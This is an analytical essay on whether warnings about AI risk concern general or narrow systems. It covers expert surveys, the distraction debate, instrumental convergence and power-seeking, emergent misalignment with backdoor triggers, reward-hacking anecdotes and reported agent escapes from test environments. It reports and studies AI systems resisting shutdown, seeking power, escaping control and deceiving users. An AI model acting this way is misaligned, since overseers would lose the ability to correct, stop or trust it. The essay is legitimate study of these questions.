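Of these warnings, only Turing's, Good's and the 2025 statement are solely about a machine with superhuman general abilities. The letter on autonomous weapons is entirely about narrow systems, and Wiener's 1960 warning applies to any machine too fast to interrupt. These documents are famous rather than representative, so the proportions mean little. But the weapons letter alone disproves the claim that prominent warnings about AI are always about general AI.

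Some people have given more than one kind of warning, so anyone asking what they feared has to specify which warning they mean. Stephen Hawking, for example, warned about "full artificial intelligence" in a BBC interview in December 2014, and seven months later he signed an open letter about autonomous weapons such as armed quadcopters.

### Where the wording leaves room for doubt

The pause letter presents its dangers as four questions: whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda, to automate all the jobs, to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilisation.

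Only about half of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training is about AGI. Its question about nonhuman minds clearly concerns something like AGI, and its question about control probably does too. But language models could already write propaganda in 2023, and automating every job would take either a general machine or an enormous number of narrow ones. The signatories wanted to pause the next generation of general-purpose AI, which laboratories were preparing to train whether or not it would amount to AGI.

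The 2025 statement defines superintelligence precisely, but some of the harms it covers do not depend on superintelligence. Its preamble lists losses of civil liberties and risks to national security among its concerns. A government could take away civil liberties with face recognition and a database of its citizens' movements, so a ban on superintelligence would not address all the listed dangers.

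The Statement on AI Risk is the hardest case because it does not specify what kind of AI it means. It says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a worldwide priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many of the signatories probably had AGI or superintelligence in mind. Among them, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been warning about machines more intelligent than people, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei lead companies that are trying to build very capable general systems. It is also more natural to fear extinction from a superior intelligence than from a narrow system such as a chess program.

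The sentence can also be read more broadly, though. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, proposed a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. Three years earlier, he had defended the broader view in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he co-wrote. A central theme of the paper is that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to become a source of existential risk.

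AI might also contribute to extinction without directly causing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could make other existential risks worse through their effects on politics and society. For example, software that spreads false reports during a nuclear crisis could make nuclear war more likely. A signatory with this kind of risk in mind could fully endorse the statement without believing that AGI is possible.

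The list of signatories suggests that they did not all share one technical idea of the danger. It includes the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, along with AI researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said when it released the statement that bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks were also important and urgent risks. The claim that the signatories "really mean" strong AI may be right about most of them, but it relies on their biographies, because the statement doesn't specify the kind of AI.

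The 2026 statement presents a different problem, because its signatories attribute the warning to the company they are criticising. They write that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build "recursively self-improving AI", although the company itself warns that such AI could slip out of people's control or concentrate power. Someone who doubts that AI could ever escape control can still sign this, objecting only that the company believes it could and proceeds anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is more direct and calls the attempt to build such AI reckless in itself.

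Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, explains recursive self-improvement as AI systems building better AI systems. This resembles Good's loop, but Good's machine surpasses people at everything, while these systems need to be skilled only at AI research. A program that could do nothing else would be narrow by the usual definition, although research involves so many skills that such a program may be hard to build. Concentrating power and escaping control are also different harms, because AI could concentrate power by doing exactly what its owners want but would have to act against them to escape control.

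This wording allowed people who had disagreed about extinction to sign the same statement. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had argued publicly against the 2023 statement, signed in 2026, and so did Max Tegmark, who had signed the earlier one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. Dario Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, runs the company that the 2026 statement attacks.

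### Strong and weak narratives

Readers often see a warning in shortened form. The article by Hawking and his colleagues begins its list of dangers with autonomous weapons, but CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gives it the title "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines". Anyone who saw only that title would miss the article's concerns about weapons and the economy. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends Good's famous sentence at the last invention people need make and leaves out the condition that the machine be docile, so the sentence reads as a promise.

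An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence crowds out other topics because books by Tegmark and Bostrom made it easy to discuss. The expert said the books were full of wonderful stories about how AGI might emerge and go wrong, but added that being easy to discuss did not make superintelligence the greatest risk.

*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) divides stories about AI into two kinds. Strong AI narratives give AI "humanlike or superhuman faculties", as in tales of conscious robots or predictions of superintelligence. Weak AI narratives are about narrow systems and what they do. According to the paper, weak narratives often matter more because they shape how people use and regulate the machines they already have.

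Strong and weak AI narratives both appear in fiction and in news. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) has a weak AI narrative because it is built around a voice assistant. In the same year, newspapers carried a strong narrative when they reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics, but he did not claim that it had general intelligence. The strong category therefore includes stories about minds as well as stories about abilities.

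Bory and colleagues classify both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk as strong narratives. They fear that such documents will draw attention away from bias, fake images and artists' copyrights, although they accept that nobody can rule out the futures described. Both classifications are debatable. They quote the pause letter's words about nonhuman minds but leave out its question about propaganda, which is close to their own concern about fake news. They also read a strong narrative into the Statement on AI Risk, although the word "AI" does not imply one by itself.

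They also treat all existing systems, including ChatGPT, as narrow AI, which implies that any warning about a general system is about something hypothetical. But ChatGPT is general-purpose AI, even if it falls far short of AGI. Dividing AI into existing narrow systems and hypothetical general ones therefore leaves out warnings about ChatGPT's successors that are based on what it already does.

### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

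Specialists disagree about the warnings too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. The survey gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

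Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. The table shows the results for five of the nine statements before respondents read the passage.

| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
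|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

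Field found that the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool were likely to think that someone could always switch it off and that others were overstating the risks. Those who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation were likely to think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

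The experts disagree mainly about autonomy. This differs from the dispute over whether AI is narrow or general, because someone can accept that AGI is coming and still think of it as a tool. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are independent, and that language models have a broad understanding but no objectives of their own. Another thought the most common mistake was to assume that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models, which is the opposite of the complaint that they are talking only about strong AI.

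The clusters describe beliefs, and Field does not say how many people belong to each. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and also that such risks are overstated. A person can consistently think that a danger is real and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

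Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. An important idea in that literature is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

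The evidence that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism is thin. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also had respondents read either Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed in either case. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but if lack of knowledge mattered a great deal, the reading might have had some effect.

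People with strong opinions about AI safety may also have been more likely to answer, and only 87 respondents reached the last part of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The two clusters are plausible, but these percentages are not reliable estimates for AI researchers in general.

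### The charge of distraction

Many critics think warnings of extinction distract from the risks AI poses now. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the same case in *Scientific American*. They and others point to biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography, which have known victims. They also argue that talk of extinction helps technology companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the claim about distraction as one of three common arguments against taking existential risk seriously.

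Critics still make this charge. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology, such as routine chatbot errors. She and Hendrycks both consider Anthropic's reputation for safety undeserved, but he thinks the company is hurrying towards a catastrophe.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle of risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to the complaint that extinction is speculative, because a small chance of it could still deserve attention. But it does not answer critics who worry that this attention distracts from other problems.

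The suspicion about company interests is difficult to test. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. People who wanted only to advertise their products would have little reason to ask for this. But the companies lose nothing today by preparing for a possible later slowdown, so the statement need not change a suspicious reader's mind.

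The effect on public concern is easier to measure. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats, all about immediate harms, or all about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated the outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

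The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about those threats, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They mostly did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

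One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, so they corrected for the striking results that so many tests produce by chance. After the correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third, larger experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a small fall but not with one of 0.42.

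The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction soon makes people stop caring about bias. They are less informative about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants answered after seeing a single set of headlines. Participants also didn't have to choose between stories, as editors do. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to put the story about a biased hiring program elsewhere, where readers may miss it and so never worry about the bias.

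Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article gives no results for these. Even those results would not show what happens to funding and legislation, which depend on a much smaller group of people. A foundation with a fixed budget can move a grant from research on discrimination to research on superintelligence while the public remains as worried about discrimination as before. A parliamentary committee can use its only hearing of the month to discuss the wrong danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

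To find out whether talk of extinction takes money from other work, someone would need to compare what funders paid for before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimate what they would have funded without the warnings. Total funding may also have changed. A donor who fears extinction may never have intended to support research on biased hiring, in which case that research loses nothing.

Bory and colleagues worry that fear of losing control could derail necessary policymaking, but most of the policies they examine suggest otherwise. Politicians start with grand language, as when a draft report for the European Parliament compared AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The laws that follow tend to deal with ordinary systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, public services and border control. Lawmakers completed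 the Act in 2024, after both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, so much of that list was in place before the warnings appeared.

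## Whether losing control of AI requires general capability

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, is the harm that most plausibly requires a general machine. An armed quadcopter needs only a narrow skill to kill people, but once it lands it cannot prevent somebody from taking out the battery. To stay out of human hands for good, a machine would seem to need many abilities at once. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

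1. The system pursues a goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown against human resistance takes skill in many domains.
4. So only a general system could succeed.

People who fear AI supplied most of this argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with goals would resist shutdown. Bostrom generalised the idea, and his *Superintelligence* lists the skills a machine would need to take over. Critics accept the conclusion and add that nobody has built such a machine.

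One objection to the argument is that machines may not pursue goals, or may have goals but no strong reason to avoid shutdown, which would make any system less dangerous, however general. Another is that resisting people may take only a few skills, in which case systems that fall short of AGI would be more dangerous than the argument implies.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he told a conference audience that unless its designers were very careful, even this robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro (2016) shortened the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. He wrote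 that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that some adults in his audiences had shouted at him angrily.

No real chess engine behaves like this. An engine works through the legal moves and possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects. Its calculations represent only arrangements of pieces, not a power cable or a person walking towards the plug, and none of its legal moves would affect either. The engine has a goal in the limited sense that it selects winning moves, but it never compares a future in which it is running with one in which it is not.

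Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on an academic blog, criticises Omohundro for treating existing AI as goal-seeking in his sense. The criticism is fair for chess engines, but Omohundro's chess robot has a model of the world that includes itself, and it can do things other than move pieces. Such a robot could predict that someone is about to switch it off and that it will then play no more chess, and search for an action that lets it keep playing. Although it is described as a chess robot, it is not a narrow system, because it can also plan something like a burglary.

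A language model acquires some of what the chess engine lacks without anyone intending it. Its training text contains many descriptions of computers, switches and people turning machines off, so it can represent its own shutdown, and an agent built on it can also act. This partly supports the critics, because the systems that have a usable model of shutdown so far are general-purpose ones, although they acquired it without reaching AGI.

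A system that can model shutdown may still have no goal that shutdown would frustrate. The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced AI need not be an agent. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, an essay in his newsletter, describes intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, which a system can have without being anything like a person. Drexler also objects that safety researchers imagine machines that keep modifying themselves as they work, when developers usually train a model before using it.

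He may be right that nobody has to build agents, but companies build them because customers want a system that takes an instruction and finishes the job. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that Bostrom and the essayist Gwern had worried about this, since a tool becomes more useful with every task its owner hands over to it.

### From a goal to self-preservation

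Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned Omohundro's reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, self-preservation, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources among these aims. Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

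Samuel, who had told Wiener that a machine has no will, would have asked who gave the robot its wish to survive. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists among sceptics' objections the similar claim that someone has to program a drive for self-preservation. In Russell's example, nobody programs one. The programmer asks for coffee, and the robot must stay switched on to fetch it, so staying on becomes one of what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". Even if someone did have to program the drive, a malicious programmer could do so, and Yampolskiy considers deliberately dangerous AI the hardest case for sceptics to dismiss.

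Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in 2021. In a much simplified example, a robot stands at a junction where it can either switch itself off or go down a corridor to one of three rooms. Suppose its goal is picked at random, so that each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best one for that goal. Three times out of four, the best policy is to stay on and enter the corridor. With 99 rooms, this rises to 99 times out of 100. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises the real theorem as a tendency of the best policies for random rewards to move towards "high-power states", roughly those that leave the most options open.

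However, developers do not pick goals at random. If a company has spent months training the robot to stop when told to, the number of rooms is a poor guide to what it will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards such choices but not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that the case for resisting shutdown needs no such bias. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, the agent achieves less of it when shut down early.

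That answer gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but it leaves open how far the agent would go to avoid it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this gap by noting that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would be useful to the claim that agents will probably pursue it. The case for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly points out that self-preservation might conflict with an agent's respect for what people want.

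An agent might lack such scruples because its training went wrong. Thorstad recounts several small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. A third learned to open chests with keys, but in a place full of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

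Thorstad doubts that mistakes on this scale would carry over to systems with a broad understanding of human values. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model could tell what people would approve of, which a con artist can also do. Thorstad himself distinguishes between knowing that something is useful and pursuing it, and the same distinction applies to knowing that something is right and doing it.

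The length of the task also matters. A coffee robot needs to survive only until it has delivered the coffee, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* concentrates on goals with a much broader scope. An agent that has to maximise an airline's profits indefinitely might benefit from gaining power, whereas one that only has to book a flight by five o'clock would benefit little.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, since we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Whether a fortune or a seat in parliament gives an agent more power, for example, depends on its plans. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,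 adds that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

These objections don't refute the modest claim that an agent with an unfinished job has a reason to avoid shutdown. The strength of that reason depends on the job, what else the agent values and its chances of success. If Tarsney is right, the reason is easiest to predict in the most powerful systems, so the critics are right to associate it with capability.

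### Paperclips

The best-known example of a machine that pursues its goal too far is Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the passage that *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* quotes, it resists every attempt to change this goal and turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The essay, which looks for a plausible account of how AI might cause a disaster, calls this and other examples "kind of silly".

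The machine in the paperclip story would need a wide range of abilities to convert a planet into factories. It would have to find ore, design equipment, obtain money or do without it, and defeat the governments that tried to stop it. People sometimes take the story as a warning about narrow AI because the machine's goal is so narrow. But a real paperclip machine can only bend wire. If it ran all night by mistake, it would make too many paperclips, and its owner would turn it off in the morning.

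Wiener's bottle factory resembles the wire-bending machine. It could ruin its owner if he noticed the problem too late, but it could not stop him from acting once he had noticed. Bostrom's machine can stop people from intervening, and this ability does not depend on how narrow its goal is.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This contradicts the common response that anything clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, and a developer who trains a model on human writing and rewards it for behaving well is not choosing among all of them. Thorstad complains that the usual stories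 assume a superintelligence that can be given goals only as crude formulas.

### Why resisting people might take many skills

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes six areas in which a machine might excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bengio and colleagues likewise think an AI system would need a range of advanced capabilities to escape control, including the ability to deceive, copy itself and adapt. Together, such abilities could let a system disable oversight and hide its actions. Most leading developers now test new models for some of these abilities.

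The best reason to think a machine would need so many abilities is that people adapt. Suppose a program that is superb at breaking into computers, but at nothing else, spreads to a thousand servers. Engineers fix the flaw it used, and it finds another. They then disconnect the servers, and the program has to persuade or pay someone to plug them back in. Its opponents can keep switching to measures that it lacks the skills to counter, and they need to find only one weakness that it cannot repair.

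This reasoning assumes that people notice the problem, have time to respond and agree on what to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same dependence as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Nobody can measure the two in common units, so the formula is only a way of organising the discussion. It does show that the gap G can grow even when AI stays the same, for example if a company dismisses the staff who monitor its agents. Fairly limited systems can also become hard to control when they are numerous or connected to important decisions.

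How much ability a system needs also depends on what counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a broad definition and holds that people can lose some degree of control through AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to rely on AI too much. The argument about many skills applies only to the active kind, because only then does the machine have to overcome resistance.

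### Systems that fall short of AGI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to describe the least that a dangerous machine would need in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He named three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
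- Strategic awareness: its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

A chess engine is superhuman at a task that brings no power, plans only in chess positions and has no strategic awareness. A system that meets all three conditions need not be AGI, because the "some tasks" it must excel at could be far fewer than most tasks. It might be the best hacker and negotiator in the world but unable to count the mugs in a picture. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites Carlsmith among researchers who do not assume any specific level of generality.

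A system that meets Carlsmith's conditions is not narrow, because understanding what power over people would bring requires knowing a good deal about companies, laws, armies and what frightens people. The conditions therefore count against the claim that only AGI could escape control, but they do not support the claim that a single-purpose program could.

Carlsmith also assigned personal probabilities to the six premises that Thorstad examines, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He gave 65% that people can build such systems by 2070, 80% that they have strong incentives to do so, 40% that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, 65% that some of the misaligned ones seek power in ways that do great damage, 40% that this grows into the disempowerment of all humanity, and 95% that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying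 these gives about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. The 40% for the disempowerment of all humanity is the relevant figure here, since it reflects his doubt that a system able to do great damage could also overcome everyone then trying to stop it.

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives three sets of conditions for an AI to seek power in this way. It has to be enough of an agent, its motives have to concern the right sort of outcome, and its options have to make the attempt worthwhile. A system with no realistic chance of success may not meet the last set even if its motives favor taking over, which is another reason to limit its options.

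Andrew Critch and David Krueger's ARCHES paper calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people would be unable to stop the transformation. This definition is based on the technology's effects and does not mention general intelligence. Critch and Krueger suggest that a technology might become prepotent by outdoing human civilisation in any one of three respects: developing technology, planning and coordinating socially, or copying itself faster than people can remove the copies.

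Copying is the narrowest of these abilities, and simple things already do it well. In November 1988 a worm written by the graduate student Robert Morris spread to thousands of computers on the early internet, faster than he intended. Administrators disconnected machines, worked out how the worm spread and removed it within days, because it could not change its methods when they changed theirs. The measles virus has no intelligence, yet it still circulates after more than half a century of vaccination, so something can resist determined human efforts without skill in many domains. But the virus has not taken over the world, and it is doubtful that copying alone, however fast, could give a machine that kind of control.

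A system that was superhuman only at AI research might be useless at persuasion, strategy and hacking, but it could build a machine that was good at all three. Bostrom thought that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could go on to acquire the other abilities. A critic could correctly say that a general system did the harm in the end, but an inspector who looked only for general systems would not notice the danger until the narrow system had already produced one.

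The owners of an AI that does AI research might ask it to build a more capable model and then lose control of that model. This could happen even if the first AI had no motive to escape.

This may not happen quickly, for reasons besides the number of skills that AI research takes. Everitt and colleagues report an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that extra speed may not turn into extra intelligence, since a dog would lose to a decent chess player however fast it thought. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

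Drexler imagines advanced AI as many narrow services that together can do the work of a general system, rather than as a single powerful machine. One service designs circuits, another translates, another writes programs, another tests them, and some develop new services. He told Everitt and colleagues in 2017 that AI development increasingly carried out by such tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent. He meant this partly as reassurance, since none of the services would need to make long-term plans of its own.

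Narrow services are less reassuring if somebody connects them in a loop. Suppose one program chooses the next task, others carry it out, and another scores the result and sends the score back to the first. The system as a whole then pursues a high score, although each program does only one job. Everitt and colleagues note that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent in this way. The owner may also find it hard to tell which program to switch off, particularly if several serve other customers.

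Whether Drexler's services are a counterexample depends on whether the network counts as one system or many. If it counts as one, it can be called general, and the conclusion that losing control requires general capability still stands. Someone who tests each program separately will find only narrow tools and may approve them all.

### Narrow training and broad behaviour

Experiments with language models suggest that narrow work does not always keep a system's behaviour narrow. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of a single task. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects.

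After training on flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The effect nearly vanished when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving someone who trusted it.

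Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then behaved badly on unrelated questions only when they included the phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have missed the problem.

These results weaken Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. GPT-4o presumably knew as much about right and wrong after the extra training as before, but it acted on that knowledge less reliably. The results also give the critics some support. The damage spread because GPT-4o was general enough to do many other things, whereas a chess engine trained to blunder would only play bad chess.

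However, the experiment involved no loss of control. Most of the model's answers were still acceptable, the bad ones were only text, and the model had no chance to resist anyone. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training a model on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore its good behaviour.

Events outside the laboratory come closer to the feared harm. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems. The agents were built on general-purpose models, as the critics would expect, but they did not have to surpass people at most things to get out. Leaving a test environment is a much smaller achievement than evading people who know about the escape and are trying to end it.

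### Capability and power

The most developed case against fears of losing control of AI accepts that AI will become far more capable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They think discussions of risk should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence.

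*Existential and/or Normal Technology* reproduces a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare two views of how AI could get out of control. In the view they oppose, greater capability leads almost automatically to greater power, so the task is to make sure that powerful systems are benign. In their own view, people can keep a capable system from gaining power. For example, a hospital may own a program that diagnoses better than its doctors and still not let it order drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect employers to try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and they expect a system that takes orders too literally, as the paperclip machine does, to fail at that stage.

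They do not think self-improvement would change this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of the thesis, argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where a better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a more capable program still needs someone to give it access.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also separates intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He objects that defining intelligence by success in achieving goals, as Legg and Hutter do, would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin got his way because millions of people carried out his orders. This example favours the sceptics less clearly than it may seem to, because if power comes largely from position, a system of ordinary ability could be hard to remove once people had put it in charge of enough. General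 intelligence would then matter less to the danger than both sides suppose.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its biggest disagreement with them is about self-improvement. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, eventually producing models that can do what Narayanan and Kapoor think AI cannot. It also argues that the least careful users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to adopt a new program, but the owners of the chatbot Grok released an untested update that called itself "MechaHitler", withdrew it briefly and restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. AI laboratories face little regulation and can immediately use a new model to help build the next.

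The group agrees that auditing and monitoring work while AI is close to the human level, but expects them to fail later. It explains why with a borrowed joke about computer security, in which a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations that face opponents like Mossad have to worry about whether their own agents are loyal, and the group thinks developers of superintelligence will have to worry about this too.

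Narayanan and Kapoor dispute some of the evidence about rapid adoption. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes, and in 2024 only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself recursively.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability does not turn into power by itself. Their separation of the two is least convincing for hacking and persuasion, because these are skills for gaining access that nobody has granted. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their essay contains no comparable prediction about breaking into computers, and AI agents have now entered systems without the owners' permission.

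The two sides also disagree about how to treat the remaining uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. Uncertainty about whether a danger exists is a reason to study it and does not justify assuming that the danger is absent.

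### Newport and the Hugging Face attacks

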